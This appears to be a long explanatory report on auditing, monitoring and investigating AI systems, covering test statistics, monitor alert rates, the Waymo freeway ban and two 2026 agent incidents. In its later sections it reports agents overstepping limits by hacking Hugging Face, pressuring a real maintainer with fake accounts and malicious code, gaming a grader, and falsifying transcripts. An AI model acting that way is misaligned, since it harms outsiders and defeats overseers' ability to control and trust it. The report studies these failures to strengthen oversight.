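If a chatbot completes 300 tests without a failure, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is no more than about 1%. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of tests. If the chatbot has a million conversations a day, a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures a day. The true number may be zero, but the auditor cannot tell from these tests. To bring the limit down to 100 failures a day, the auditor would need about 30,000 tests without a failure.

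The same calculation applies to tests of dangerous abilities. Kimi K3 did not run code of its choice on the target in any of 41 attack-development tasks, which is compatible with a success rate of up to about 7% on such tasks.

The 1% limit also depends on the 300 tests being independent. If the auditor asked 30 questions 10 times each, the answers to any one question will tend to resemble each other. Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size:

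effective size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of answers, *m* the number of repeats per question and *ρ* the correlation between answers to the same question. With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 answers are equivalent to about 55 independent ones, and the limit rises to about 5%. If the chatbot always gives the same answer when a question is repeated, the equivalent is only 30, and the limit is nearly 10%, or 100,000 failures a day. NIST argues in its publication AI 800-3 that evaluators should use an explicit statistical model to analyse results, which would make them state assumptions like these.

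If the grading model catches only 80% of failures, the original limit rises from 1% to about 1.2%. If it cannot detect a certain kind of failure at all, the test sets no limit on how often that kind occurs.

Finally, the questions have to resemble real use. An auditor who tests only polite, well-spelled questions will probably underestimate the failure rate, and some models behave differently when the questions look like a test. Deliberately hostile questions lead to an overestimate. DeepSeek's 94% figure comes from malicious requests with a jailbreak attached, which ordinary users rarely send, so it is useful for judging what an attacker could obtain but not for predicting how many customers will see a harmful answer.

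If a failure would be serious even at a rate of one in a million conversations, the auditor would need to run about three million tests without seeing it. A busy chatbot has that many real conversations in three days, so checking its answers to real users is usually more practical for very rare failures.

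## Monitoring a system with software while it runs

A busy chatbot can hold more conversations in a day than an audit team could read in a year, so software has to do most of the reading. The Etzionis made an early case for this in 2016, in the same article that describes ethics bots. They proposed "AI Guardians", software that would oversee other AI systems and keep them within the law.

### The case for AI Guardians

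In *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, the Etzionis argue that people cannot oversee AI systems unaided. The systems keep learning after launch, so they can drift from their programmers' guidelines faster than anyone could follow. They are also opaque, because some owners keep the code secret, most people could not understand it anyway, and some programs are too complicated even for their programmers. Finally, the systems act on their own. Automatic emergency brakes already stop cars without waiting for the driver, and some car owners complain of sudden stops for no reason.

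The argument that systems need monitoring because they keep learning is weaker for many systems governments use today. OxRec applied the same faulty formulas for seven years, and a language model's weights normally stay fixed until the developer releases a new version. But a vendor can replace a version without the agency noticing, and the people the system judges also change, so someone still has to keep checking it.

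The Etzionis describe several kinds of guardian. Etzioni and Etzioni (2016), in *Keeping AI Legal*, a companion article for lawyers, add further examples.

| Guardian | Task | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Interrogator | Finds out why a system did something | Why one manufacturer's drones keep crashing; whether a bank's program learned of a customer's cancer from hospital records or guessed it from her shopping |
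| Auditor | Checks decisions afterwards | Whether software that recommends treatment in intensive care advised well; whether financial planning software favours products that its developers profit from |
| Monitor | Watches the system as it runs | Rides along in a driverless car, in case the car learns from human drivers to break the speed limit |
| Enforcer | Acts on a breach | Warns a military contractor whose computers hackers keep entering; if the contractor ignores it, alerts the clients or suspends the contractor's clearance |

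The interrogator's task is the hardest. In the Etzionis' main example, a bank orders lending software that must not use race or any substitute for it, such as a zip code. Three years later, rejected black applicants show that the bank lent to white applicants whose credit scores were no better. A court has to decide whether the bank secretly told the programmers to use race or the program came to use a substitute without instruction, because the law punishes deliberate offences more severely. The Etzionis argue that no human expert could tell which had happened by reading the program.

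The court could answer part of its question with software that resubmits thousands of applications, changing one detail each time, to find out which details matter. It would also need the emails, specifications and records of changes to the code, which people can read, because these are more likely to contain the evidence if somebody at the bank gave an improper order.

A guardian can be simpler than the system it oversees. The Etzionis compare it to a household circuit breaker, which is very reliable though far simpler than the wiring and appliances it protects, and which a person can trip in an emergency. The comparison works well for a speed limit, because a simple device can measure speed, as it can current, but no such device can measure discrimination. Electricity also can't learn to get round a breaker, whereas Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) warn in *Regulating autonomous and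 agentic AI* that training may reward AI agents for getting round monitoring that obstructs their goals.

Etzioni and Etzioni admit that they have no new answer to the question of who should oversee the oversight software. They want people to have the final say, with an off switch on every system, including this software. A passenger could usually overrule a driverless car, but if the passenger then drove dangerously, the software would pull the car over. The enforcer fits this principle least well. It seems reasonable for a program to stop a car, but an official should decide whether a company loses its clearance, because the company may have a good explanation that somebody needs to hear.

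### What governments could measure

The Etzionis mostly describe guardians for individual systems. Two later proposals cover what a government should track across a whole country. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) distinguish measurement, which reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which is repeated measurement over time. Their main example is face recognition. In 2018 a research project called Gender Shades found that several companies' software worked better for some genders and skin types than for others, and IBM updated its system in response. A year later, NIST tested more than a hundred systems and also found large differences between groups.

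Both tests were snapshots of products that companies keep updating. Whittlestone and Clark suggest that governments run such tests continuously and publish rankings, so that buyers can compare products and companies compete to improve. They also suggest that governments track research progress, the computing power that developers use, and cases of harm.

Under Whittlestone and Clark's plan, a government would test only what an ordinary customer can buy, using existing test datasets. This keeps costs low and avoids most disputes over trade secrets. However, companies may train their models on a test set that stays the same for years, and a customer's access does not show what happened to the people a system judged. Whittlestone and Clark also warn that a measurement office could produce figures no policymaker needs, so they recommend starting with small pilots for departments that have asked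 a specific question.

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, want governments to request data from inside the companies too. They list three kinds:

- where organisations have installed AI models, for example the volume of use in each industry
- how people use the applications, including the purpose of requests and how often the AI uses tools such as a web browser
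- incidents and effects, including refused requests, closed accounts and reports of harm

Complaints are more useful when combined with usage data. Fifty complaints about a tool that screens CVs would be alarming if it had handled a thousand applications, but much less so if it had handled ten million. Usage data could also show that many employers rely on the same few tools, in which case one tool's bias could hurt an applicant's chances at many of them. Stein and colleagues point to drug regulation as a model. The US Food and Drug Administration combines data on whole populations with reports from individual doctors, and can add a warning to a drug or take it off the market.

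Companies have reasons to supply poor data. If a government collects figures on misuse, a company that searches less thoroughly for it will report less. Users who agree to share their chats may differ from those who refuse. When people run a downloadable model on their own computers, no central company has the usage data.

### From logs to suspension

National figures can help identify which systems to examine, but an agency needs to watch each system it runs more closely. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe oversight as a loop in which people monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene, then keep monitoring to see what the intervention changed. A national benefits agency whose software decides claims could apply this loop as follows.

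1. The system logs every decision, with the input, the output, the time, the version of the software and any change that an official made. Without the version, nobody can tell whether an update caused a problem.
2. The agency chooses indicators. Some follow exact rules. For example, the log's timestamps show whether the agency stopped a payment before an official had reviewed the case. Others require judgement, such as whether the reason in a decision letter matches the claimant's file. A few appear only in totals, such as the share of appeals that older claimants win.
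3. It sets a threshold for each indicator in advance and writes down what will happen if the system crosses it. One payment stopped without review might be enough for an alert, while a rise in successful appeals might need a month of data.
4. The monitoring software sends each alert to a named person, with the evidence and a deadline.
5. That person reviews the case and decides whether the alert is real. A reviewer who sees only a red light can do little except trust it or ignore it.
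6. Somebody intervenes, by correcting one decision, switching off one function or suspending the whole system.

Gaube and colleagues also separate three layers of oversight. An official may correct a single decision at once, developers may look for patterns over weeks and retrain the model, and compliance staff may enforce the law or a contract. Staff in each layer need a way to pass problems to the others, because an official can correct a repeated mistake in each claimant's case, but only the developers can stop the system from making it again.

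Human reviewers are the weak point in step 5. Gaube and colleagues note that people are bad at staying alert when they watch passively for long periods, and that productivity targets can reward staff for accepting the AI's output quickly. An agency can reduce these problems by rotating reviewers, mixing in planted cases and not judging staff by how many alerts they close.

Step 6 requires someone with the authority to stop the system, and a way to continue the work without it. The Dutch probation service seems to have lacked a way to work without OxRec, since it kept using it for seven months after the inspectors' first warning. A benefits agency should know before launch how many staff it would need to decide claims by hand, and should occasionally practise deciding them that way.

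### A million decisions and 10,940 alerts

Suppose the agency makes a million decisions a year, and in 1,000 of them the letter gives a reason that does not match the file. The monitoring software catches 95% of these breaches and wrongly flags 1% of the other letters.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| No breach | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

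Only 950 of the 10,940 alerts are real, so the monitor's precision is 8.7%. The cause is a low base rate, as with the fraud flags in the first section, but here the burden falls on the agency's staff. If each alert takes 10 minutes to review, reviewing them all takes about 1,800 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. A reviewer who comes to expect false alerts may start closing alerts unread and miss the real breaches.

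Raising the share of breaches caught from 95% to 99% would barely help, since it would add only 40 real alerts a year. Cutting the rate of false flags from 1% to 0.1% would remove about 9,000 alerts a year and raise the precision to 49%.

If the agency cannot make the software that accurate, it can add a slower, more careful second check on the flagged letters only. Suppose this check keeps 95% of the real alerts and removes 90% of the false ones. Reviewers would then get about 1,900 alerts, of which nearly half would be real. But the second check would also discard about 48 real breaches, raising the number missed from 50 to about 98. The calculation assumes that the two checks make different mistakes, but two programs built on the same language model may well misclassify the same letters.

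The 95% figure is hard to verify. Only about one in 20,000 unflagged letters contains a breach, so an auditor who read a thousand at random would almost certainly find none. A more practical test is to plant faulty letters in a copy of the data and count how many the monitor catches. If it catches 285 out of 300, its true detection rate on faults like those is probably between about 92% and 97%. The planted faults need to be varied, because a monitor may be good at detecting a missing reason but bad at detecting a plausible but wrong one.

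Exact rules largely avoid these problems. A program that compares two timestamps will almost never raise a false alarm unless the log is wrong. Agencies should therefore turn as many requirements as they can into exact checks and use the judgement-based monitor only for the rest.

### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

A monitor that runs all year has many chances to be wrong. Suppose it tests every week whether breaches have become more common, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

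1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%

With 20 indicators, the agency should expect about 52 false alarms a year. Pooling all the data since January and testing the growing total each week reduces false alarms, but not enough. After 10 such tests, the chance of a false alarm is about 19%, and it keeps rising with more tests.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% chance of a false alarm among the year's 52 tests, allowing about 0.1% for each. This keeps the yearly chance below 5%, but a moderate rise in breaches may go unnoticed for a long time. The agency also has to know in advance how many tests it will run, which is awkward for a system that it checks every hour.

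Sequential tests solve the problem in a better way, because they allow for a check after every new case. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the best-known version during the Second World War. Take a more common fault than the mismatched letters, such as a missing document, and suppose that the agency tolerates it in 1% of decisions but wants an alarm if the rate reaches 3%. Reviewers check a random stream of decisions, and the software keeps a running ratio of how well the two rates explain the results. The ratio starts at 1. Each faulty decision multiplies it by 0.03/0.01, which is 3, and each clean one multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, which is about 0.98. After *b* faulty and *c* clean decisions,

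ratio = 3*ᵇ* × (0.97/0.99)*ᶜ*

The alarm goes off when the ratio reaches 20. Three faults among the first 17 decisions would set it off, as would five among the first 127.

The number 20 comes from the 5% limit, since 1/0.05 = 20. If the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97/0.99) = 1, so the ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with one euro has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 euros, however long the game lasts. The software can therefore check the ratio every minute for ten years without exceeding the 5% limit.

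If the fault rate is 3% from the start, the alarm comes after about 260 decisions on average. A long period with few faults makes the test slower to respond. After 500 decisions with five faults, the ratio has fallen to about 0.01, and if the rate then jumps to 3%, the alarm will take about 600 more decisions. Engineers therefore often use a variant called CUSUM, which resets the ratio to 1 whenever it falls below 1. CUSUM detects a sudden change much sooner, but it no longer limits the lifetime risk of a false alarm, because every reset creates another chance of one. This tradeoff is usually worthwhile for a system that an agency will run for years, provided the agency sets the threshold according to how many false alarms its staff can handle.

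### Monitoring by the operator or by the state

The organisation that operates a system can monitor it most easily, because it already has the logs, understands the work and can correct a mistake within minutes. But it may not want to find problems. Reed and colleagues point out that careful monitoring produces evidence against the organisation, which could plead ignorance if it did only the minimum. Evidence gathered for one regulator can also show breaches of other laws. For example, if a bank finds bias because the financial regulator told it to look, the same finding may show that it has broken data protection law and the EU AI Act.

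A state monitor has this conflict only when it watches the state's own systems. It can also see patterns that no single company can. Suppose 100 banks each get about 100 complaints a month, and an update to a model they all use raises complaints by 5%. One bank would see about 105, well within normal variation. The regulator would see the total rise from 10,000 to 10,500, about five times the usual random variation, and could be confident that something had changed.

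Etzioni and Etzioni expect guardians to need a tiny fraction of the time and money that human inspectors would. That is plausible for reading the logs but not for reviewing the alerts. A state monitor also adds the cost of getting thousands of organisations to supply data in the same format. Stein and colleagues, citing research on drug safety studies, warn that the quality of monitoring can suffer when companies pay for their own.

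The Etzionis also argue that guardians are less likely than people to violate privacy, because software has no motives. However, the officials who control the software have motives, and a government that could read every bank's or chatbot's logs would learn a great deal about people who had done nothing wrong.

The Etzionis observe that free societies do not want every law enforced, since most people break one at some point, and that courts therefore forbid "fishing expeditions", searches for any wrongdoing that might turn up. AI makes such searches easier. New York's Domain Awareness System, which the city began testing in 2012, combines street cameras, licence plate readers and other sensors, and keeps the data for at least five years. The Etzionis propose laws that would automatically erase most such records after a short time and require AI Guardians to audit the surveillance programs.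 A guardian could check whether the police had deleted a record on time, but only if the police let it search every place where they might have kept a copy.

In most cases the operator should keep the logs and run the monitor, while the state receives totals, sends its own test cases, and opens individual records only for a stated reason or in a random sample. This exposes far fewer people's records than giving the state a central copy of everything, and an operator that cannot predict which records the state will open has less to gain from ignoring problems. The law should also limit how the state uses what it finds. If an inspector opens a benefit file to check whether the agency treated the claimant properly, the file should not become evidence in a fraud case against the claimant.

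### What exists and what remains a proposal

| Arrangement | Who monitors | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU database of moderation decisions | Platforms report; the Commission and the public can analyse | Running since September 2023 |
| Driverless-car oversight in California | Companies report; the Department of Motor Vehicles can restrict permits | Running, under rules updated in 2026 |
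| Monitoring duties in the EU AI Act | Providers and users of high-risk systems | Law; most duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI-enabled financial supervision in the UK | Financial Conduct Authority | Recommended in July 2026 |
| AI Guardians that enforce the law themselves | Regulators, courts and owners | Proposed in 2016 |

The Digital Services Act requires an online platform to tell a user why it has removed their post, made it less visible or suspended their account. All but the smallest platforms must also send those reasons, without personal data, to the European Commission's public database. Each entry gives the type of restriction, the legal or contractual ground, and whether software detected the content or made the decision. Researchers can therefore see, for example, when a platform suddenly starts automating many more of its decisions.

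The database is one of the few places where a government continuously collects AI-assisted decisions on a very large scale. But platforms describe their own decisions, and the entries do not include the posts, so nobody can tell from the database whether a removal was right. It also has no entries for harmful posts that a platform left up. An auditor has the same two problems with a fraud detector if the only records available are of the cases it flagged.

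The European Commission can also use its powers to investigate platforms, with help from the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which opened in Seville in 2023. The centre's scientists and engineers study how platforms' algorithms behave and help investigators interpret data and run tests. The power to fine a platform stays with the Commission.

The AI Act relies mainly on monitoring by providers and users. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its use, and Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must monitor it and keep its logs. If the organisation has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and tell the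 provider and the authorities. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate reporting duties.

Reed and colleagues regard the duty to suspend as absolute, whereas most other duties require only reasonable care. But an organisation has to stop only once it has reason to suspect a risk, so one that monitors badly will have fewer reasons to stop. Regulators could counter this by treating missing indicators as a fault, without waiting for proof of harm.

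### The UK's proposal for financial supervision

*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), commissioned by the board of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), contains the most detailed plan for a state monitor. At present, supervisors mostly read reports from firms and then ask questions. Sheldon Mills recommends that the FCA consider using AI to track outcomes across firms in near real time, including complaints, prices and signs of market abuse. His main argument is that an update to a shared model may affect many firms slightly, and each may see too little to act before the harm is widespread.

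Mills places AI tools on a scale of five human roles, from operating the AI as a tool to only observing while it acts continuously. He would let the FCA's own AI go as far as the fourth role, in which a supervisor approves actions that the software prepares, such as requests for information. Supervisors would also make all enforcement decisions.

That limit is sensible, but its value depends on how many requests supervisors have to review and how many of those are unjustified. A supervisor who has to approve 40 requests a day, nearly all of which look fine, can start approving them out of habit. The FCA could test this by planting unjustified requests among the real ones and publishing the share that its supervisors reject.

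Mills also foresees the FCA's software communicating directly with firms' software. He is cautious about this because firms would have to supply much more structured data, and small firms might need simpler systems and more time. He also warns that closer monitoring could discourage reasonable risk-taking unless the FCA adjusts its thresholds. A regulator that sees every small deviation has to choose which ones to ignore, which it rarely had to do when it saw only annual reports. The FCA's board and executives have to decide whether to adopt any of this.

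### California's restriction on Waymo

Driverless cars are the closest existing example of a system that the state monitors and can stop. The US road safety regulator has required companies to report certain crashes since 2021. In California, companies also need permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test cars on public roads or carry passengers. The state's updated rules expand data reporting and add enforcement tools, according to Sierra Daily News. Emergency officials can also send a company an electronic order to keep its cars out of an area. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that the cars then have two minutes to leave or turn away, and that a company that fails to comply can have its permit restricted or suspended.

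The state has used such powers before. The company Cruise lost its permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver, according to the California State Assembly.

On 5 November 2026, three cars run by Waymo, the largest operator, drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars holding back traffic on Highway 280 in San Francisco, and a video of it spread widely. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", as the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports.

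The DMV acted within a week, although nobody had been hurt and no car had hit anything. A system that counted only crashes would have recorded nothing on either day. An average over all of Waymo's driving would have been almost as uninformative, because a handful of incidents would hardly change the rate over the more than 60 million miles the company has driven in California since 2023. The useful indicator was whether cars were entering closed work zones, where people were on foot.

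Waymo's cars had driven into construction zones on 18 May, after which the DMV imposed its earlier restrictions and the company made corrections, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The November incidents were therefore evidence that the corrections had not been enough. An agency that writes down its thresholds in advance could specify that the same fault after a repair leads to a stronger response than the first time.

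The restriction was also limited to freeways, so Waymo's cars kept running on ordinary streets, where the DMV had not identified the same danger. The order applied only in California, but Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company paused its freeway rides in every other market too, so the decision affected passengers outside the state.

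People, including whoever filmed the car on Highway 280, seem to have done at least as much as oversight software to reveal the problem. If road crews could send cars the same kind of electronic order that emergency officials can, software might have kept the three cars out of the closure on Route 101.

The restriction will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the fault. That is harder while its cars are off the freeways, because the monitor no longer receives data from the conditions that caused the trouble. Waymo could test the fix in simulations, on a closed track or in cars with a human driver ready to take over. As with the chatbot tests, 300 varied, staged closures without a failure would suggest a failure rate of no more than about 1%. That rate might still be too high for a service that provides hundreds of thousands of rides a week.

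## Investigating safety incidents involving AI agents

California could act against Waymo within a week partly because the cars made their mistakes on public roads, where people could see and film them. An AI agent, which carries out multi-step tasks by using tools and acting on other computer systems, can do harm that nobody sees. Investigators then have to work out from computer records what the agent did and why.

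An incident investigator starts from one known failure and looks for its causes, whereas a planned audit measures a sample against criteria set beforehand. The evidence may be disappearing, no existing criterion may cover what happened, and the organisation that holds the records may expect a lawsuit. An investigation can explain a failure in far more detail than an audit can, but unlike an audit, it can't show how common such failures are.

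### Two incidents in July 2026

On 8 July OpenAI began testing how well its models could attack software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. METR, a private organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a model that OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype not intended for release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

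Perhaps 30–40% of the test's tasks were impossible to solve in the permitted way. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to fool the program that graded them. They seem to have broken into Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked, rather than to steal answers. They expected the grading program to check how they had obtained their answers, but METR understands that OpenAI had never set up such a check.

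Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. The company noticed suspicious activity in its systems on 19 July, eight days after the attack began, and linked it to Hugging Face the next day, according to *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

The second incident happened during a government test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and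 AISI has found no resulting harm.

### Preserving the logs

The first step is to stop the system and copy every record it could alter. AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of its first alert. For an agent, the records should include its instructions and permissions, the model version, every action and result, and any reasoning the model wrote down. Investigators also need records from the systems it acted on.

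Agents can tamper with this evidence. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it reviewed, so those parts did not match what the computer had done. All the cases it found were small, obvious experiments, but more skilful forgeries would have been harder to find. By the time OpenAI copied the agents' message board on 20 July, agents had enough control of the underlying system that they could feasibly have edited old messages, though METR thinks it unlikely that they did.

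An investigator should compare two sets of records that the agent could not easily have altered together. METR drew 100 messages at random from the message board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It estimated from this that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The check takes little work and would work equally well on a benefits agency's case files and system logs.

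Logs can also show whether similar incidents occurred. Anthropic announced in July that it had found three incidents in which its models reached real systems during tests, and by September it had raised the count to four. It then searched its transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the search flagged. Anthropic reports that the review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

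### Reconstructing what the agents did

Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. Because a single transcript could be millions of words long, they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another summarised a plainly deceptive act without making the deception clear. METR could not rule out that some of the agents had lied.

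The message board's existence and rough size are well established, because the messages survive. METR's account of why the agents acted is less certain, because it depends more on summaries that people could only spot-check.

OpenAI also limited the investigation. It set the dates and could remove non-public information from the published report, although METR states that the report discloses any important removals. The agreed terms excluded the adequacy of OpenAI's safeguards, how training had produced the behaviour, and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. A regulator would probably have started with those questions. METR acknowledges that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

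OpenAI extended a planned two-day visit to six days and supplied more than four times as many transcripts after METR pointed out gaps, but METR had to rely on the company's goodwill. A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* argued that companies should give investigators the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US plane crashes, and that if companies refuse, the law should require it for sufficiently severe incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has proposed that companies log incidents systematically and that independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

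### Replaying the incident with one factor changed

A reconstruction shows what happened, but not whether it would have happened under slightly different conditions. To find that out, investigators can put the model back in the same situation, change one thing and see whether it behaves differently. As with chatbot tests, they need many runs, and they need a simulated target so that the test doesn't harm anyone.

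AISI tested whether Mythos 5 had attacked people during the exercise because it thought they were fictional, since it had called them "personas". *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers returned to the point just before the model submitted the malicious code, when it was relying on a summary of its earlier work. They added up to 16 clarifications to the summary, for example that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, running 25 trials at each of nine levels of clarification.

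The clarifications had no effect on how often attacks occurred, though they should have made attacks less common if a simple misunderstanding had been the cause. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued in every trial. But when the researchers asked it directly, it needed only about four clarifications to answer, more often than not, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

The researchers then added a section to the summary forbidding the attack outright, but Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 trials. The ban clearly helped, but with so few trials, the true attack rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

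Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model engages in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it favours conclusions that let it finish the task. They listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In some answers, Mythos 5 treated dates in 2026 as a sign that its surroundings were fake, although it was 2026. The researchers found no clearly bad arguments for the opposite conclusion, as one would expect if the task were biasing the reasoning. But they lacked information about how Anthropic had trained the model. Reed and colleagues also warn that a model's stated reasoning need not have any connection with the truth.

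The replay also differed from the incident. The researchers removed misleading words such as "persona" from the summary in all their trials, including those with no clarifications. Their results are therefore stronger evidence about what Mythos 5 does when its notes are accurate than about the effect those words had in July.

METR could not replay the Hugging Face attack with the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted that model. Securing a model after it leads an attack is sensible, but an incident law should require the developer to keep a copy that investigators can run in isolation.

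### Separating the model from its setting

An incident usually has several causes, which different people can fix. Investigators can separate the causes by comparing runs that differ in only one respect. The table gives three such comparisons from the AISI case, including a count from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

| What differed | Result |
|---|---|
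| The model, in the original exercise | Unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs with Mythos 5, 1 of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol and none of 44 with the five other models |
| Clarifications about the maintainer, in the replay | No change in how often Mythos 5 attacked |
| An explicit ban on attacking, in the replay | Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 trials |

The first comparison points to the model as the cause, since the exercise gave every model much the same opportunity. However, the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate and instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used. The nine runs are therefore weaker evidence than nine separate decisions to attack would be.

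The setting also mattered. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible within the rules. The mistake cannot explain all the misbehaviour, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed. An investigator would measure how much the mistake contributed by comparing the rates of misbehaviour in the two kinds of run.

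The attack on the real project therefore required both a model that would carry it out and a setting that allowed it. AISI could have prevented the attack by restricting the internet connection, and Anthropic might have prevented it with better training. In the four incidents that Anthropic reviewed in September, the setting seems more to blame. In those tests, which an outside partner had built, Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access.

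A ministry that buys an agent from a vendor will face the same problem. Reed and colleagues point out that the developer knows the model's weaknesses, the organisation using it knows the task, and companies in between may have altered the system. An investigator who can question only one of these parties will probably blame whatever that party controls.

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested whether the problem went beyond Mythos 5 by giving eight models 100 invented scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six did so in 8% or fewer, and two never did. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver an attack, but mainly because of practical obstacles, according to its written reasoning, so it might attack if the obstacles were smaller.

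Newer Anthropic models scored 1% or less, and their reasoning mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. They also suspected a test of their behaviour much more often than Mythos 5, which considered the possibility in only 2% of runs. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). More simulated tests of the same kind are unlikely to settle this. Records of the newer models' behaviour in real work would be better evidence.

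### When a government tester causes the incident

AISI exists to find dangerous behaviour before it reaches the public, and in a sense the exercise succeeded. But the maintainer had not agreed to take part in a government test, and a suspicious person, rather than any technical barrier, stopped the malicious code. The agents had been acting against outsiders for up to three days before general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine.

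AISI had given Mythos 5 access to the internet, so the model did not escape from its test environment. AISI admits that it had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. A company that made the same admission to a regulator could expect a penalty. A public body that tests agents should have to meet at least the standard it would apply to companies, particularly since developers let it switch off protections that ordinary customers cannot.

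AISI has decided to require a justification for internet access in each test, to monitor tests as they run, and to check that the intended solution works. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) adds that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. It would also help if somebody outside the testing team had to approve any test that could reach strangers.

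AISI also investigated itself, so it had an interest in blaming the model, just as Anthropic, which carried out the other assessment, had an interest in blaming the setting. Both were still fairly hard on themselves. AISI published its mistakes within about a week, and Anthropic concluded that its model had engaged in severe overreach and dishonesty (Arghire, 2026, *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*). AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review, which should cover the decision to allow internet access as well as the model's behaviour.

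### What the incidents show about ordinary use

The rates from these tests shouldn't be applied to an agent that answers letters for a tax office, because the tested agents were attempting hard hacking tasks with filters against cyberattacks switched off. METR thinks those filters would probably have blocked many of the actions against Hugging Face. AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing, which is somewhat reassuring, though an organisation that doesn't monitor its agents might not notice it.

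Some of the conditions behind the incidents are common in ordinary office work, where agents also get impossible tasks, internet access and jobs so long that they have to rely on their own summaries. An agent reconciling two sets of accounts that do not match might invent an entry instead of reporting that it failed. Models can also mistake real work for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI as saying that this idea appeared in 0.76% of its internal use of a model. At that rate, an agency that gave agents 10,000 tasks a month would have about 76 such cases, although most might be harmless.

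Before an agency deploys an agent, an auditor could give it impossible tasks in an isolated copy of the agency's systems and count how often the agent reports that it failed. The auditor should also check that the agent's permissions make the worst actions impossible. Instructions alone are not enough, since Mythos 5 sometimes violated an explicit ban.

### The European Commission's powers and the research exemption

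On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and restrict the model's access to the EU market. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents "without undue delay".

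Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission had reportedly already asked them how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers think the Act does not cover such tests because it exempts research, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026).

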